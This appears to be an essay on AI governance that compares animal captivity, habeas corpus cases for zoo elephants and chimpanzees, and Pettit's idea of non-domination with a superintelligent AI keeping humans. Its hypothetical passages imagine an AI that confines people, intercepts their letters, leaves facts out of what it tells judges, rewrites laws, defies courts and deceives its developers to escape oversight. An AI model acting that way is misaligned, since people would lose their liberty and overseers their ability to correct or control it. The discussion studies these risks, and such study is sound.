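On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditors or specify how they should test, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

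The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace one that is too critical, and under a voluntary accord it would not be fined for doing so.

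Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that from 2028 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* calls it the first law in the country to require such audits. The audit rule covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

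The auditors check whether a company has followed the framework it wrote. The law lists what the framework must cover, including the use of outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, so a company cannot leave out a difficult subject. But the company sets its own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. If it sets them too high and follows them, it could pass the audit, much as a farmer could satisfy a cruelty law by using customary stalls.

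Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. The objection has some force, but it is also a reason to write them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million, and lawmakers added that it gives private citizens no new way to sue. For the smallest company subject to the audit rule, $3 million would be about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

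Despite these similarities, people affected by AI are in a much better position than hens, and do not depend on a sympathetic outsider to notice that something is wrong with their lives. Their elected representatives passed the Illinois bill 110 to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other. Voters can ask for stricter thresholds or a right to sue, and vote out representatives who refuse. They can also work as auditors, report what they see at an AI company, and sue under other laws if it harms them. None of this guarantees good rules, since companies can spend more on lobbying than most voters can.

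They would lose much of this advantage if an AI became the keeper and wrote the rules. In the hypothetical town, the AI could inspect every home every day and never miss a dry water bowl, so it would have none of the American inspectors' problems. But if it also decided what counted as a breach and what to do about it, the residents would have to take its word that it was treating them properly. They would need their own inspectors, who could see its records and understand them.

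The Illinois law addresses a small part of this problem. From 2028, a developer that learns a model has deceived it to escape oversight, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, must tell the state within 72 hours. The duty is useful only if the developer discovers the deception, which may become harder as models get better at deceiving.

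## Court challenges to a custodian

If inspectors fail to protect an elephant, it has no claim of its own under American welfare law. A government agency may act against a zoo that breaks the rules, but not against one that follows them, even if the elephant would be much better off elsewhere. Animal advocates have therefore tried habeas corpus, a much older court procedure that requires a custodian to justify holding someone.

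### How habeas corpus works

The name comes from a Latin command to a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge. The details vary from place to place, but a case usually goes through five steps:

1. The captive, or somebody acting for the captive, files a petition that names the custodian and explains why the confinement is unlawful.
2. A judge assumes that the facts in the petition are true and considers whether they could entitle the captive to release. If they couldn't, the case ends here.
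3. Otherwise, the judge orders the custodian to respond.
4. The custodian has to give a legal ground for the confinement, and both sides may present evidence.
5. If the ground is inadequate, the judge orders the captive's release or, in some cases, a transfer to a different custodian.

Judge Wilson, dissenting in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (DiFiore, 2022), a New York case about an elephant called Happy, recounts one of the most famous uses of habeas corpus. In 1772 three abolitionists petitioned an English court on behalf of James Sommersett, an enslaved man confined on a ship bound for Jamaica. The slaveholder replied that he was holding Sommersett for sale abroad because Sommersett had left and refused to serve him. The judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled that this reason was insufficient and freed Sommersett.

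Sommersett's case shows that the custodian need not be a government and that someone else can file the petition on the captive's behalf. Elephants need someone else to file, but a judge may still ask why a particular stranger should speak for them. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the trial judge decided that the Nonhuman Rights Project, the American organisation behind most of these cases, had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the zoo's five elephants.

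Habeas corpus appeals to advocates because it does not require proof of cruelty. In Happy's case, the Nonhuman Rights Project did not dispute that the Bronx Zoo complied with every law on elephant care, so a complaint under those laws would have failed. The question in a habeas case, as the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026) puts it, is "By what right do you hold this being?" A prisoner can reasonably ask this however well they are treated. The procedure therefore suits people who think captive animals have a right to liberty as well as a claim to decent welfare.

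American judges have usually stopped animal cases at the second step. In one exception, a Pittsburgh judge ordered the city's zoo in January 2026 to respond to a petition filed on behalf of five elephants. WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group's lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo* reports that the zoo asked her to dismiss the petition and would have to justify the confinement at a full hearing only if she refused. The Nonhuman Rights Project counted her order as the third of its kind for animals in American history.

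### From Tommy to Mari and Vaigai

One of the earliest petitions was for Tommy, a chimpanzee in New York. In 2014 an appeal court held that he could not have a right to liberty because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. A second attempt, for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko, also failed, and in 2018 the state's highest court declined to hear an appeal. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that decision but criticised the lower courts' reasoning, and the Nonhuman Rights Project has relied on his opinion since.

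The same court did agree to hear Happy's case. People had taken her from the wild when she was about a year old, and she had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. Since 2006 she had lived without a companion, though she could touch another elephant through a barrier. The petition asked for her transfer to a sanctuary. The zoo's chief vet thought the move would cause her substantial stress and put her health at serious risk.

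| Animals | Court and date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | New York Court of Appeals, 14 June 2022 | 5–2 | Refused, because habeas corpus protects only humans |
| Five elephants at a Colorado zoo | Colorado Supreme Court, 21 January 2025 | 6–0 | Refused, because the state's statute covers only persons |
| Seven chimpanzees at a Michigan zoo | Michigan Court of Appeals, 17 October 2025 | 3–0 | Refused, because animals are property and not persons |
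| Cecilia, a chimpanzee at an Argentine zoo | Third Court of Guarantees, Mendoza, 3 November 2016 | One judge | Granted, with transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil |

None of the American courts in the table decided whether the animals would be better off elsewhere. The Colorado trial judge assumed for the sake of argument that the elephants would be, but dismissed the petition because the zoo was breaking no law. The Michigan zoo did not have to respond, according to Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case*. WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in U.P. zoo* (2026) reports that the state's highest court declined the case in July 2026. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, arguing that science and judge-made law evolve and that the court should explore the question further.

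The most recent case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have spent more than thirty years at Honolulu's zoo. Hawaii's Supreme Court heard arguments on 9 November 2026 and has not yet ruled. As Angarone (2026) explains in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, their lawyer asked only for a hearing on whether they can go free, so winning would not by itself release them. WTOP's *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (2026) adds that a ruling would probably apply only to these two elephants.

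Petitioners have done better in some other countries. Besides Cecilia's case, Wilson cites a 2020 ruling in which the Islamabad High Court ordered an elephant moved from a zoo to a sanctuary. In Ecuador, a woman petitioned for the return of Estrellita, a woolly monkey she had kept at home for years until officials took her to a zoo. Estrellita had already died there, but the Constitutional Court still considered the case, and in 2022 it recognised that individual wild animals can hold rights under the constitution's protection of nature.

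### Duties and rights

Most of the American cases turn on legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights in law, which is separate from moral personhood. The argument that defeated Tommy runs as follows:

1. Only a being that can bear legal duties can be a legal person.
2. A chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties.
3. So a chimpanzee is not a legal person.
4. Habeas corpus protects only legal persons.
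5. So nobody can use it on behalf of a chimpanzee.

The first premise is the weakest. Fahey pointed out that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet nobody would object to a habeas petition for a baby or for a parent with dementia. Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for the majority in Happy's case, avoided this problem by comparing species. She reasoned that humans in general can accept legal duties, whereas animals can do so neither "individually nor collectively".

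But it is hard to see why a baby should have rights because other people can bear duties. Wilson thinks the premise comes from social contract theory, in which people gain the benefits of society by accepting its obligations. He replies that nothing in the theory lets some members of a species accept obligations on behalf of the others. In his view, we give rights to infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities because we want to, and we could do the same for elephants. This explains how elephants could have the right, but doesn't show that they should have it.

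Wilson also says that animals already have legal rights, since a law against capturing eagles gives eagles a right not to be captured. His argument is less convincing as stated, because a law against damaging a statue gives the statue no rights. The eagle has a right only if the law protects it at least partly for its own sake. Cruelty laws are a better example, since many exist to spare animals pain.

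### Liberty for humans only

DiFiore also argues that habeas corpus protects people "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". Judge Rivera, the other dissenter, calls this circular. The court had to decide whether the law should recognise such a right in an elephant, so it could not answer by saying that the law did not yet recognise one.

Both dissenters point out that judges once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law classed as property, and wives, whom it treated as having no legal existence apart from their husbands. DiFiore calls the comparison with elephants "odious". The dissenters reply that they are comparing the legal obstacles, not equating these people with elephants. They are right that being someone's property did not prevent a captive from using the procedure. But all those captives were human, so the history cannot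 show that the procedure should extend to other species.

The Colorado Supreme Court made a shorter argument, based on the wording of state law, which offers habeas corpus to "any person". The court reasoned that legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. It is probably right about their intent. The dictionary definition of "person" supports that reading better than the legal definition the court also cited, which includes companies even though they cannot be imprisoned.

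### Transfer and the role of judges

The courts also object that moving an animal to a sanctuary is not releasing it. The DeYoung Family Zoo (2026), which keeps the Michigan chimpanzees, called the remedy "entirely illusory" because the chimpanzees could never be free. Wilson answers with old cases about children, such as one from 1724 in which an English court used habeas corpus to move ten-year-old Frances Howland from one guardian to another, although she was very unwilling to go. Rivera adds that the only reason Happy could not live outside captivity was that people had taken her from her herd and kept her for half a century.

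This seems a good reply to a zoo, which should not benefit from having made an animal helpless. But a right that people can honour only by moving the animal to another enclosure is hardly a right to liberty. It may be closer to a right to a better keeper, and a law written to secure that right might suit elephants better than habeas corpus does.

Finally, the judges say such a large change belongs to legislatures. DiFiore expected a flood of petitions that would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and saw no clear test of which species qualified. The Michigan appeal court thought an exception for intelligent animals had "no natural stopping point", according to CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules*. In Hawaii, Justice Sabrina McKenna asked whether octopuses, reptiles and insects might come next.

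Wilson replies that judges created habeas corpus and have always developed it case by case. In the year after Sommersett's victory, only two enslaved people gained their freedom in habeas cases, both through settlements. Wilson would weigh the value of a confinement to the captive, the captor and society. He thought the Bronx Zoo had little interest in keeping Happy because it had already decided to end its elephant programme.

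DiFiore's best response is about farm animals. Wilson's test might seem to cover pigs and chickens, which live in much tighter confinement than Happy did. Wilson says it would not, because domestication has suited such animals to living with people. This is the weakest part of his opinion, since domestication alone does not suit a sow to a stall too narrow to turn around in. His reply would also let a keeper defeat later claims by breeding captives to mind captivity less, as Belyaev bred his foxes.

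The courts argue, fairly, that a ruling that cast doubt on the legality of every farm would affect millions of people who had no say in it. But leaving the protection of animals to the legislature makes them dependent on human sympathy. The case for a cautious ruling about one elephant is therefore stronger than the case for no ruling.

### When humans are the petitioners

If a superintelligent AI confined humans, an existing human court would have none of these difficulties. An adult human can bear duties and is a person under any of the statutes. She can file the petition herself and say whether she wants a different keeper or none. A baby would also qualify, because judges already accept petitions filed for babies. The court could free people instead of sending them to a sanctuary, as long as they had the means to live and somewhere to go.

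But these advantages depend partly on humans running the court. Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă*, a Romanian report on the Hawaii hearing, says that Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien held captive by humans, like the Great Gazoo in the cartoon *The Flintstones*, could use habeas corpus. Under DiFiore's reasoning, the alien could not, however intelligent it was, because it would not be human.

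An AI that ran its own courts could apply the same reasoning to us and rule that habeas corpus protects AIs because they are AIs, with liberty rights that AI law recognises. Wilson himself wrote that humans should have greater rights than elephants "if only because we make the rules", a reason that would not protect humans if AIs made the rules. Rivera's view that any autonomous being may challenge its captivity would protect humans in any court, unless the court set the standard for autonomy too high for us to meet. People who fear an AI keeper therefore have some reason to prefer her argument, even if they doubt that it covers elephants.

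Being human and able to speak has not always been enough to win release in court, either. Wilson describes how Thomas Taylor, in eighteenth-century England, confined his wife Jane to their house by locking the front door, nailing the back door shut and boarding the windows. She passed letters through a hole in a window, and people outside used them to support a petition that freed her. Deborah D'Vebre's husband put her in a madhouse, and she got out after a doctor examined her and found no reason to confine her.

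Each woman could say that she wanted to leave, but she also needed help from people her husband did not control. An AI that carried everyone's messages could intercept letters like Jane Taylor's, and one that ran all medical care could choose which doctor examined the petitioner.

In 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from central Africa, in its monkey house. He could speak, yet protests by African American ministers led to his release. The zoo's director dismissed the ministers as seeking publicity. A legal right to petition is of little use to someone who cannot reach a court or whose keepers do not take his humanity seriously.

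### What a working challenge would need

Suppose the furniture maker in the hypothetical town wants to leave, and the AI refuses to let her go. She would first need an independent judge, because an AI that decided her case would be judging itself. A human judge might be little more independent if the AI found the precedents, summarised the evidence and supplied the judge's food and housing. The AI could influence the ruling without threatening anyone, by leaving one important fact out of a summary. The judge would need a secure income from another source, and staff or tools that the AI did not control.

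The judge would also need a law that the AI could not rewrite. The zoos in New York and Colorado had a strong defence because existing laws allowed them to keep elephants. An AI that made the law could give itself the same defence for any confinement. DiFiore cites an older New York ruling that legislators may not abolish or weaken habeas corpus. The town would need a rule that stops its AI from doing either, and a right to liberty that the AI could not repeal.

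Access to evidence would be another difficulty. DiFiore pointed out that Happy's experts described elephants in general and had not commented on Happy's own situation, whereas the zoo's chief vet could describe her health and care directly. Independent measurements can change the assessment of an animal's conditions. The Honolulu elephants' exhibit covers about 1.5 acres, but Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* reports that an elephant conservation expert estimated the space they can actually use at about 1.1 acres, including the barn.

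The furniture maker's lawyer would have to be able to speak to her privately and inspect the AI's records. The AI might reply that she carries a dangerous infection, and it might be right. Doctors whom the AI did not control could test her. But if the AI's evidence were too complicated for any human to check, the judge would have to either trust the AI or release someone who might infect others. It would be safer to treat a claim that nobody could check as unproven, even though this would sometimes free a person who really was dangerous, because otherwise the AI could win every case by making its reasons too hard to follow.

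The judge would also have to act quickly. In 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a petition to stop the Los Angeles Zoo from sending two elephants, Billy and Tina, to a zoo in Tulsa. The Los Angeles Times article reports that by the next morning the zoo had announced they were already there. The court said the petition would not have stopped the move anyway, because California offers habeas corpus only to humans. Estrellita died before her case began. A judge therefore needs the power to stop a keeper from moving or altering the petitioner during the case. Otherwise, an AI that could change what people want might make the furniture maker sincerely want to withdraw her petition.

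Somebody also has to be able to enforce the judgment. A zoo director who ignored a court could expect to be fined or arrested. If the AI ran the police, the roads and the power supply, it would obey a judge only if it chose to. Developers could try to build an AI that always obeyed courts, but nobody could be sure that it would obey a ruling it strongly disagreed with. It would be safer if people also kept control of something the AI needed, such as its electricity. They would have to arrange this before the AI took charge, because afterwards it would have little reason to agree.

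For the order to help, the furniture maker must also have somewhere to go that the AI doesn't control. If the AI ran everywhere else too, the Michigan zoo's complaint about an illusory remedy would be fair.

Even then, habeas corpus would only get her out of the town. If she wanted to stay and swim in the river, she would need a way to challenge the AI's other decisions, a power that the philosopher Philip Pettit considers essential to freedom.

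## Whether a kind keeper is still a master

Pettit uses the example of a horse to explain what he means by freedom. As Shand (2014) writes in *Just Freedom*, a review of Pettit's book of that name, a rider may let the horse go where it likes, but he is still on its back and can take up the reins again at any moment. Pettit thinks freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with your choices whenever they like. In that sense the horse isn't free, even if the rider never pulls the reins. If freedom were only non-interference, meaning that nobody actually interferes with your choices, the horse would be free for as long as the reins stayed slack.

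People can be in the same position. Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* describes Nora, whose husband Thorvald adores her and lets her make all the important choices in her personal life. She can do as she likes, but only while he stays fond of her. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) recalls another of Pettit's examples, in which someone lavishes praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. The partner may never forbid anything but still controls much of what the other says and does.

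Pettit also rejects the idea that people are free if they get what they want. IEET's *Freedom* reports his objection that a prisoner could then free himself by coming to want whatever the warden allows. On that view, an AI could also free the furniture maker by talking her out of wanting to swim.

### Power that people can contest

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses the three conditions for domination that Pettit set out in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that:

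1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so arbitrarily;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

A decision is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces whoever makes it to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. It need not be random or unkind. A doctor who treats an unwilling patient for his own good acts arbitrarily even if she is right about his health.

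Someone can also interfere without dominating. Hamilton mentions Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may be grateful to a friend for locking up his drinks. If he asked for this and can have the key back, he controls the friend's power over him.

Pettit thinks that power stops being arbitrary when the people affected can effectively contest its decisions. They must be able to speak for themselves in public and challenge the reasons behind any decision. Sparrow says that power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must give reasons its citizens accept, and that they must be able to stop it when they are not convinced. A keeper that reads every note in its suggestion box and then does what it had already planned would not meet this requirement.

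The river in the hypothetical town shows how interference and domination can come apart.

| Who has power over the river | Does anyone stop her swimming? | Does anyone dominate her? |
|---|---|---|
| An elected council closes it, and residents can challenge the decision | Yes | No, if the challenge is effective |
| The AI closes it | Yes | Yes |
| The AI leaves it open but could close it at any time | No | Yes |
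| Nobody is able to close it at will | No | No |

A welfare assessor would rate both closures the same, but Pettit's account explains why the furniture maker might reasonably object to one much more than the other.

### Sparrow's argument

Minsky thought humans would be lucky if computers kept them as pets. Sparrow argues that people should not want to depend on such luck, even if it would never run out:

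1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. Anything able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI would be able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A more promising suggestion is that the AI would ask people what they wanted, listen to their discussions and carry out their decisions. Sparrow agrees that an AI could be a useful tool in this way. But citizens can overthrow a government that ignores them, and he doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligent AI, which would obey them only for as long as it wanted to.

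Developers might therefore try to guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he thinks a guarantee of good behaviour is not enough. An AI that could still harm people if it wanted to would have the same power over them as before. In his view, people's freedom would be preserved if the AI could not act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as a genuine agent. He also warns that making an AI's motives permanent would make permanent any mistakes in its idea of what is good for people.

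The point about agency is weak. Luck observes that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. The warning about mistakes is more serious and suggests that even Sparrow's own solution would not make people free in Pettit's sense. If the AI could never want to harm people, but people could not correct its idea of harm, they would be safe from malice and still have no control over it. For example, it might sincerely believe for the next thousand years that swimming in rivers is harmful.

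If the AI had no will, it arguably could not dominate anyone. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram make this argument about algorithms, and think that governing by algorithm could reduce domination under the right conditions. They also recognise that an algorithm can transmit the will of its makers, so bank customers must be able to challenge an algorithm's loan decisions. Their argument seems right for a simple loan program, but a superintelligent AI that made plans and pursued goals for years would be much harder to describe as having no will.

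### Looking the keeper in the eye

Pettit calls his informal test for domination the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is rich and the other poor, because neither is at the other's mercy. Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligent AI. They would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs and cats please people to be fed, and would find it harder to make plans while wondering how it might react.

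The eyeball test assumes that people usually know whether someone has power over them. But an AI could be such charming company that everyone in the town felt at ease with it, just as users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT. They could then pass the test while the AI decided everything of public importance. A shy man may also be unable to look his neighbour in the eye even though she has no power over him. The test is therefore more useful for starting an inquiry into who holds power than for settling it.

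Formal powers over the AI may not help either. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent AI with one limited public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can legally suspend or replace it, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost argues that it could still dominate people, because a legal power to overrule it is not enough if they cannot use that power in practice. Legislators can judge a central bank's results and change its mandate if it performs badly, but changing officials or mandates does not remove domination that comes from the gap in ability between the AI and humans.

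Rost adds that people have to recognise an arbitrary decision before they can contest it, which may be impossible if they can't follow the AI's reasoning. He concludes that Pettit's theory was not designed for this situation and that extending it would probably require new theory. He also suggests that several superintelligent AIs with different goals might check one another. This would make people freer only if they could call on one AI to restrain another, just as a dog gains no say merely because its two owners quarrel over it.

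### Luck's reply

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. He asks whether people should want a good God to exist, without assuming that one does. This God would be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly AI, and could interfere in anyone's choices even if it had never intervened in the world.

Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God. God's goodness would not give people control over God. They could not remove God from power, however carefully God listened to them, and they could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should not want God to exist. Anyone who does has to reject one of the premises.

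The argument does not work against anyone willing to accept that conclusion. But it is a good challenge to the many people who hope there is a God and dislike the idea of an AI keeper. Luck adds that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a state that dominated nobody.

Luck would change the first premise. He thinks people should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as they can while something is still able to interfere for the right reasons. He imagines two futures in which a friendly AI corrupts humans with luxury, and they decide to attack every civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI cannot act against what humans want, and they destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is better, even though it dominates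 humans.

This is partly persuasive. Most people would want something to stop the attack, and no human authority could do so if humans in general supported it. But the attack would wrong others, so the example gives no reason to let the AI decide whether the furniture maker may swim. An AI strong enough to stop all of humanity could also close a river, and Luck would have to rely on its judgement not to. His rightly motivated AI would interfere only when the harm it prevented outweighed the lost freedom. For example, it would let a parent scold a child too harshly, but not burn the child with a cigarette.

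His other example is parenting. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children proper care and intimacy without some power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. She concludes that children should have the least dominating upbringing possible, not one free of domination. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults resemble children. But Gheaus's argument depends on children having no good alternative, since they need someone to raise them. Adults can live without a superintelligent AI unless they already depend on it.

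### Hoping for a master and building one

People would decide whether to build the AI, whereas God's existence is not up to them. Someone may reasonably hope that a wise and kindly civilisation exists on a distant planet, as Luck suggests, and still object if her neighbour invites it to come and take charge. Building such a being, unlike hoping for one, would put everyone else in its power. The developers would be making that choice for billions of people, most of whom could not contest it.

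A majority's consent would not remove the problem of domination, even if developers asked for it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on the individuals in it. If so, even if humanity as a whole had agreed to the AI, each person would still have to be able to challenge what it did to her.

The comparison is also weaker because philosophers often define God as perfectly good, while an AI's goodness would depend on engineers getting it right. People may be comfortable with God's power because they think God could not turn against them. This doesn't strictly answer Luck, since Sparrow claims that domination is bad even without risk. But it may explain why God's power seems less troubling, and so why that reaction is poor evidence about AI. Kaebnick, in *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand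 of It*, also compares AI with God and warns against accepting AI blindly. He recommends regulating and understanding it, which people could begin to do before it had any power over them.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply to Luck that his approach is highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligent AI works, and even more so if they don't. Without that understanding, an AI that interfered only for the right reasons and one that was waiting for a chance to exploit people might behave identically for fifty years. Luck tells people which AI to want, but they would also need a way to tell which one they had. He says he isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligent AI would be the right kind.

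Luck is right that freedom from domination can be worth giving up, and Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But Sparrow is right that people lose this freedom even if the AI is kind, so those who want to build such an AI need to show that its benefits are worth the loss. A cure for a disease would not justify that loss if people could get the same cure from an AI they could switch off.

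### Do animals mind having a master?

Sparrow says that being a pet is a kind of slavery. If that is true of dogs, most dog owners are doing something terrible. If it isn't, the comparison with pets shows less than he thinks about what would be wrong with keeping humans.

In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) argues that dogs with kind keepers are not like slaves. In his view, something is in an animal's interests only if it makes life go better for the animal itself. He concludes that liberty is good for most animals only as a means to something else, such as less suffering, because they, unlike most adult humans, cannot form and revise an idea of a good life.

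He compares breeding and training a horse for show-jumping with doing the same to a child for gymnastics. Even if the trainers are gentle, the child loses the chance to decide what to do with her life, while the horse had no plans for its life to lose. A dog with a loving owner can still pursue its desires for food, company and exercise, but a slave with a kind master cannot choose her own way of life.

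Cochrane also uses the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero enjoys his life without knowing that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Most people think this life is bad for him, and Cochrane concludes that humans need liberty as well as pleasure. But everyone is lying to Truman, and people may be objecting to that instead. A better test would be someone who is content even though she knows that her keeper controls everything. Cochrane's contented slave comes closer, but her upbringing taught her that her life was worth less than her master's.

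Cochrane disagrees with those who defend animal liberty because it lets animals live naturally. A stag that fights over mates may be a better example of a stag, he argues, but if it loses and is injured, it is no better off for having behaved naturally. He makes a possible exception for great apes, whales and dolphins, which may be able to reflect on their desires. As a precaution, he suggests treating their confinement as harmful in itself.

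Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, gives the most useful reply. He argues that even if freedom matters to animals only as a means to other goods, keepers cannot ignore it and supply those goods directly. Keepers often do not know what an animal wants and cannot ask, and its wants can change as it grows, as a pig's do. Lack of control can also harm animals. He cites a yoked experiment in which dogs that could not stop electric shocks later showed signs of helplessness. He therefore thinks keepers should normally give animals more options than they seem to need.

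Schmidt's example is Tommy, a street dog in Santiago, Chile, who shares a name with the chimpanzee in the New York case. Tommy usually stayed with a family that fed him, but he came and went as he pleased, barked at cars and visited the neighbours. Schmidt believes this freedom was good for him. It probably was, although a dog that chases cars is also more likely to be hit by one.

Schmidt, however, defends an animal's range of options, not its freedom from domination. He asks why animals should care about a power that nobody ever uses. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* answers Cochrane more boldly, arguing that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, understood as freedom from interference or from domination.

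Schmidt's doubt seems justified, since a dog that never learns its owner has the power to abandon it cannot resent that power. But the unused power still puts the dog at risk. If an owner had a 2% chance each year of losing interest, the chance over a dog's twelve-year life would be about 22%. Laws against abandonment could protect the dog if that happened. If the chance were zero, the owner's power would probably not make the dog's life worse, though Sparrow's objection would still apply to a human.

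### Why the answer differs for humans

If Cochrane is right, a keeper who meets every need of a horse or a hen might not wrong it by keeping it behind a fence, so a good sanctuary could be an acceptable home for such animals. Confining most adult humans in the same way would still wrong them.

Humans cannot safely rely on Schmidt's reasons alone. A superintelligent AI might know what each person wanted, predict how this would change, and give everyone enough control over daily life to prevent helplessness. The better it did this, the weaker the case for freedom as a means to well-being would be. Cochrane's claim that liberty is good for humans in itself does not depend on what the keeper knows.

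Cochrane's argument depends on people being able to reflect on how they want to live. Suppose the AI bred or drugged people until their descendants lost that ability. By his standard, captivity would no longer harm those descendants in itself. A keeper must therefore not be allowed to escape the objection to captivity by removing the ability, and the people who need protection from this are those who still have it.

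Cochrane also accepts that people may choose to let others make decisions for them. Wozniak, who wanted to be the family pet, could let an AI plan his meals, work and holidays, and this need not be domination if he could take the decisions back whenever he liked. If he could not, the AI would be his master, and his initial consent would not let him contest its later decisions. He would have no right to make the same choice for his neighbours.

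## Self-government and the limits of the comparison

Self-government is a people's authority to make and change the rules it lives under. It differs from individual choice, which is each person's freedom to decide for herself within those rules. Wozniak could let an AI plan his meals without consulting anyone, but a rule about swimming in the hypothetical town's river applies to all ten thousand residents, so if humans are to make it, they have to make it together.

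The furniture maker decides which chairs to make, whom to have lunch with and what to sing in the evening, but none of these decisions can change a rule. If the AI gave her ten times as many choices of this kind, the town would be no closer to governing itself. By contrast, monks who vote on the rules of their monastery govern themselves in this respect, even if those rules tell them when to eat, sleep and speak.

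Self-government requires at least:

- shared deliberation: people can propose rules, give reasons and answer one another
- binding decisions: the result applies to everyone, including those who argued against it
- the power to revise: the same people can later change or repeal what they decided

### Politics among animals

In *Political Animals*, an essay on their 2025 book about animals' right to politics, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that animals settle more of their shared affairs than most people assume. One of their examples is a troop of olive baboons that had a strict and coercive hierarchy until tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors became more tolerant and cooperative, and young males who joined from other troops picked up the new habits, which lasted after all the original survivors had died. Similarly, rhesus macaques from despotic groups became more peaceful when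 they grew up with the more tolerant stump-tailed macaques.

These cases suggest that animal groups have customs that can change without any change in the animals' genes. But a disease started the change among the baboons, and new companions started it among the macaques. Neither case shows animals proposing a new rule or discussing whether to keep an old one.

Kept animals also lack power over most of the rules that matter to them. Chimpanzees in a zoo may settle among themselves who sits where, but not when the keeper locks the door. The town's residents lack this power too, although they can deliberate in a way that chimpanzees apparently cannot.

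### Citizens, sovereigns and denizens

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Donaldson and Kymlicka propose a scheme of political rights for animals. They argue that no sentient animal may be killed, owned or confined for human benefit, and that what else people owe an animal depends on its relationship with human society.

| Animals | Status | What people owe them | Humans in a similar position |
|---|---|---|---|
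| Domesticated, such as dogs and cows | Citizenship | Full membership of a shared society, including health care and a say in its affairs | People who depend on a society they share with an AI |
| Wild | Sovereignty | Their own territory, without settlement or outside management | People who run their own affairs on land the AI leaves alone |
| Living among people but not domesticated, such as pigeons and squirrels | Denizenship | Safe residence without full membership | People who live among the AI's machines but take no part in its society |

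Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, explains that citizenship for animals such as cows is modelled on the assistance that helps people with intellectual disabilities take part in politics. It does not involve voting. Someone who knows a dog well can tell which food and walks it prefers, and an official body could represent such preferences when a city makes decisions.

Grandjean objects that citizens must be able to answer for what they do. A feline citizen would have to respect the rights of mice, but it would be absurd to hold a cat responsible for killing one. This objection would not exclude humans from sharing a society with an AI, because humans can follow rules and answer for breaking them.

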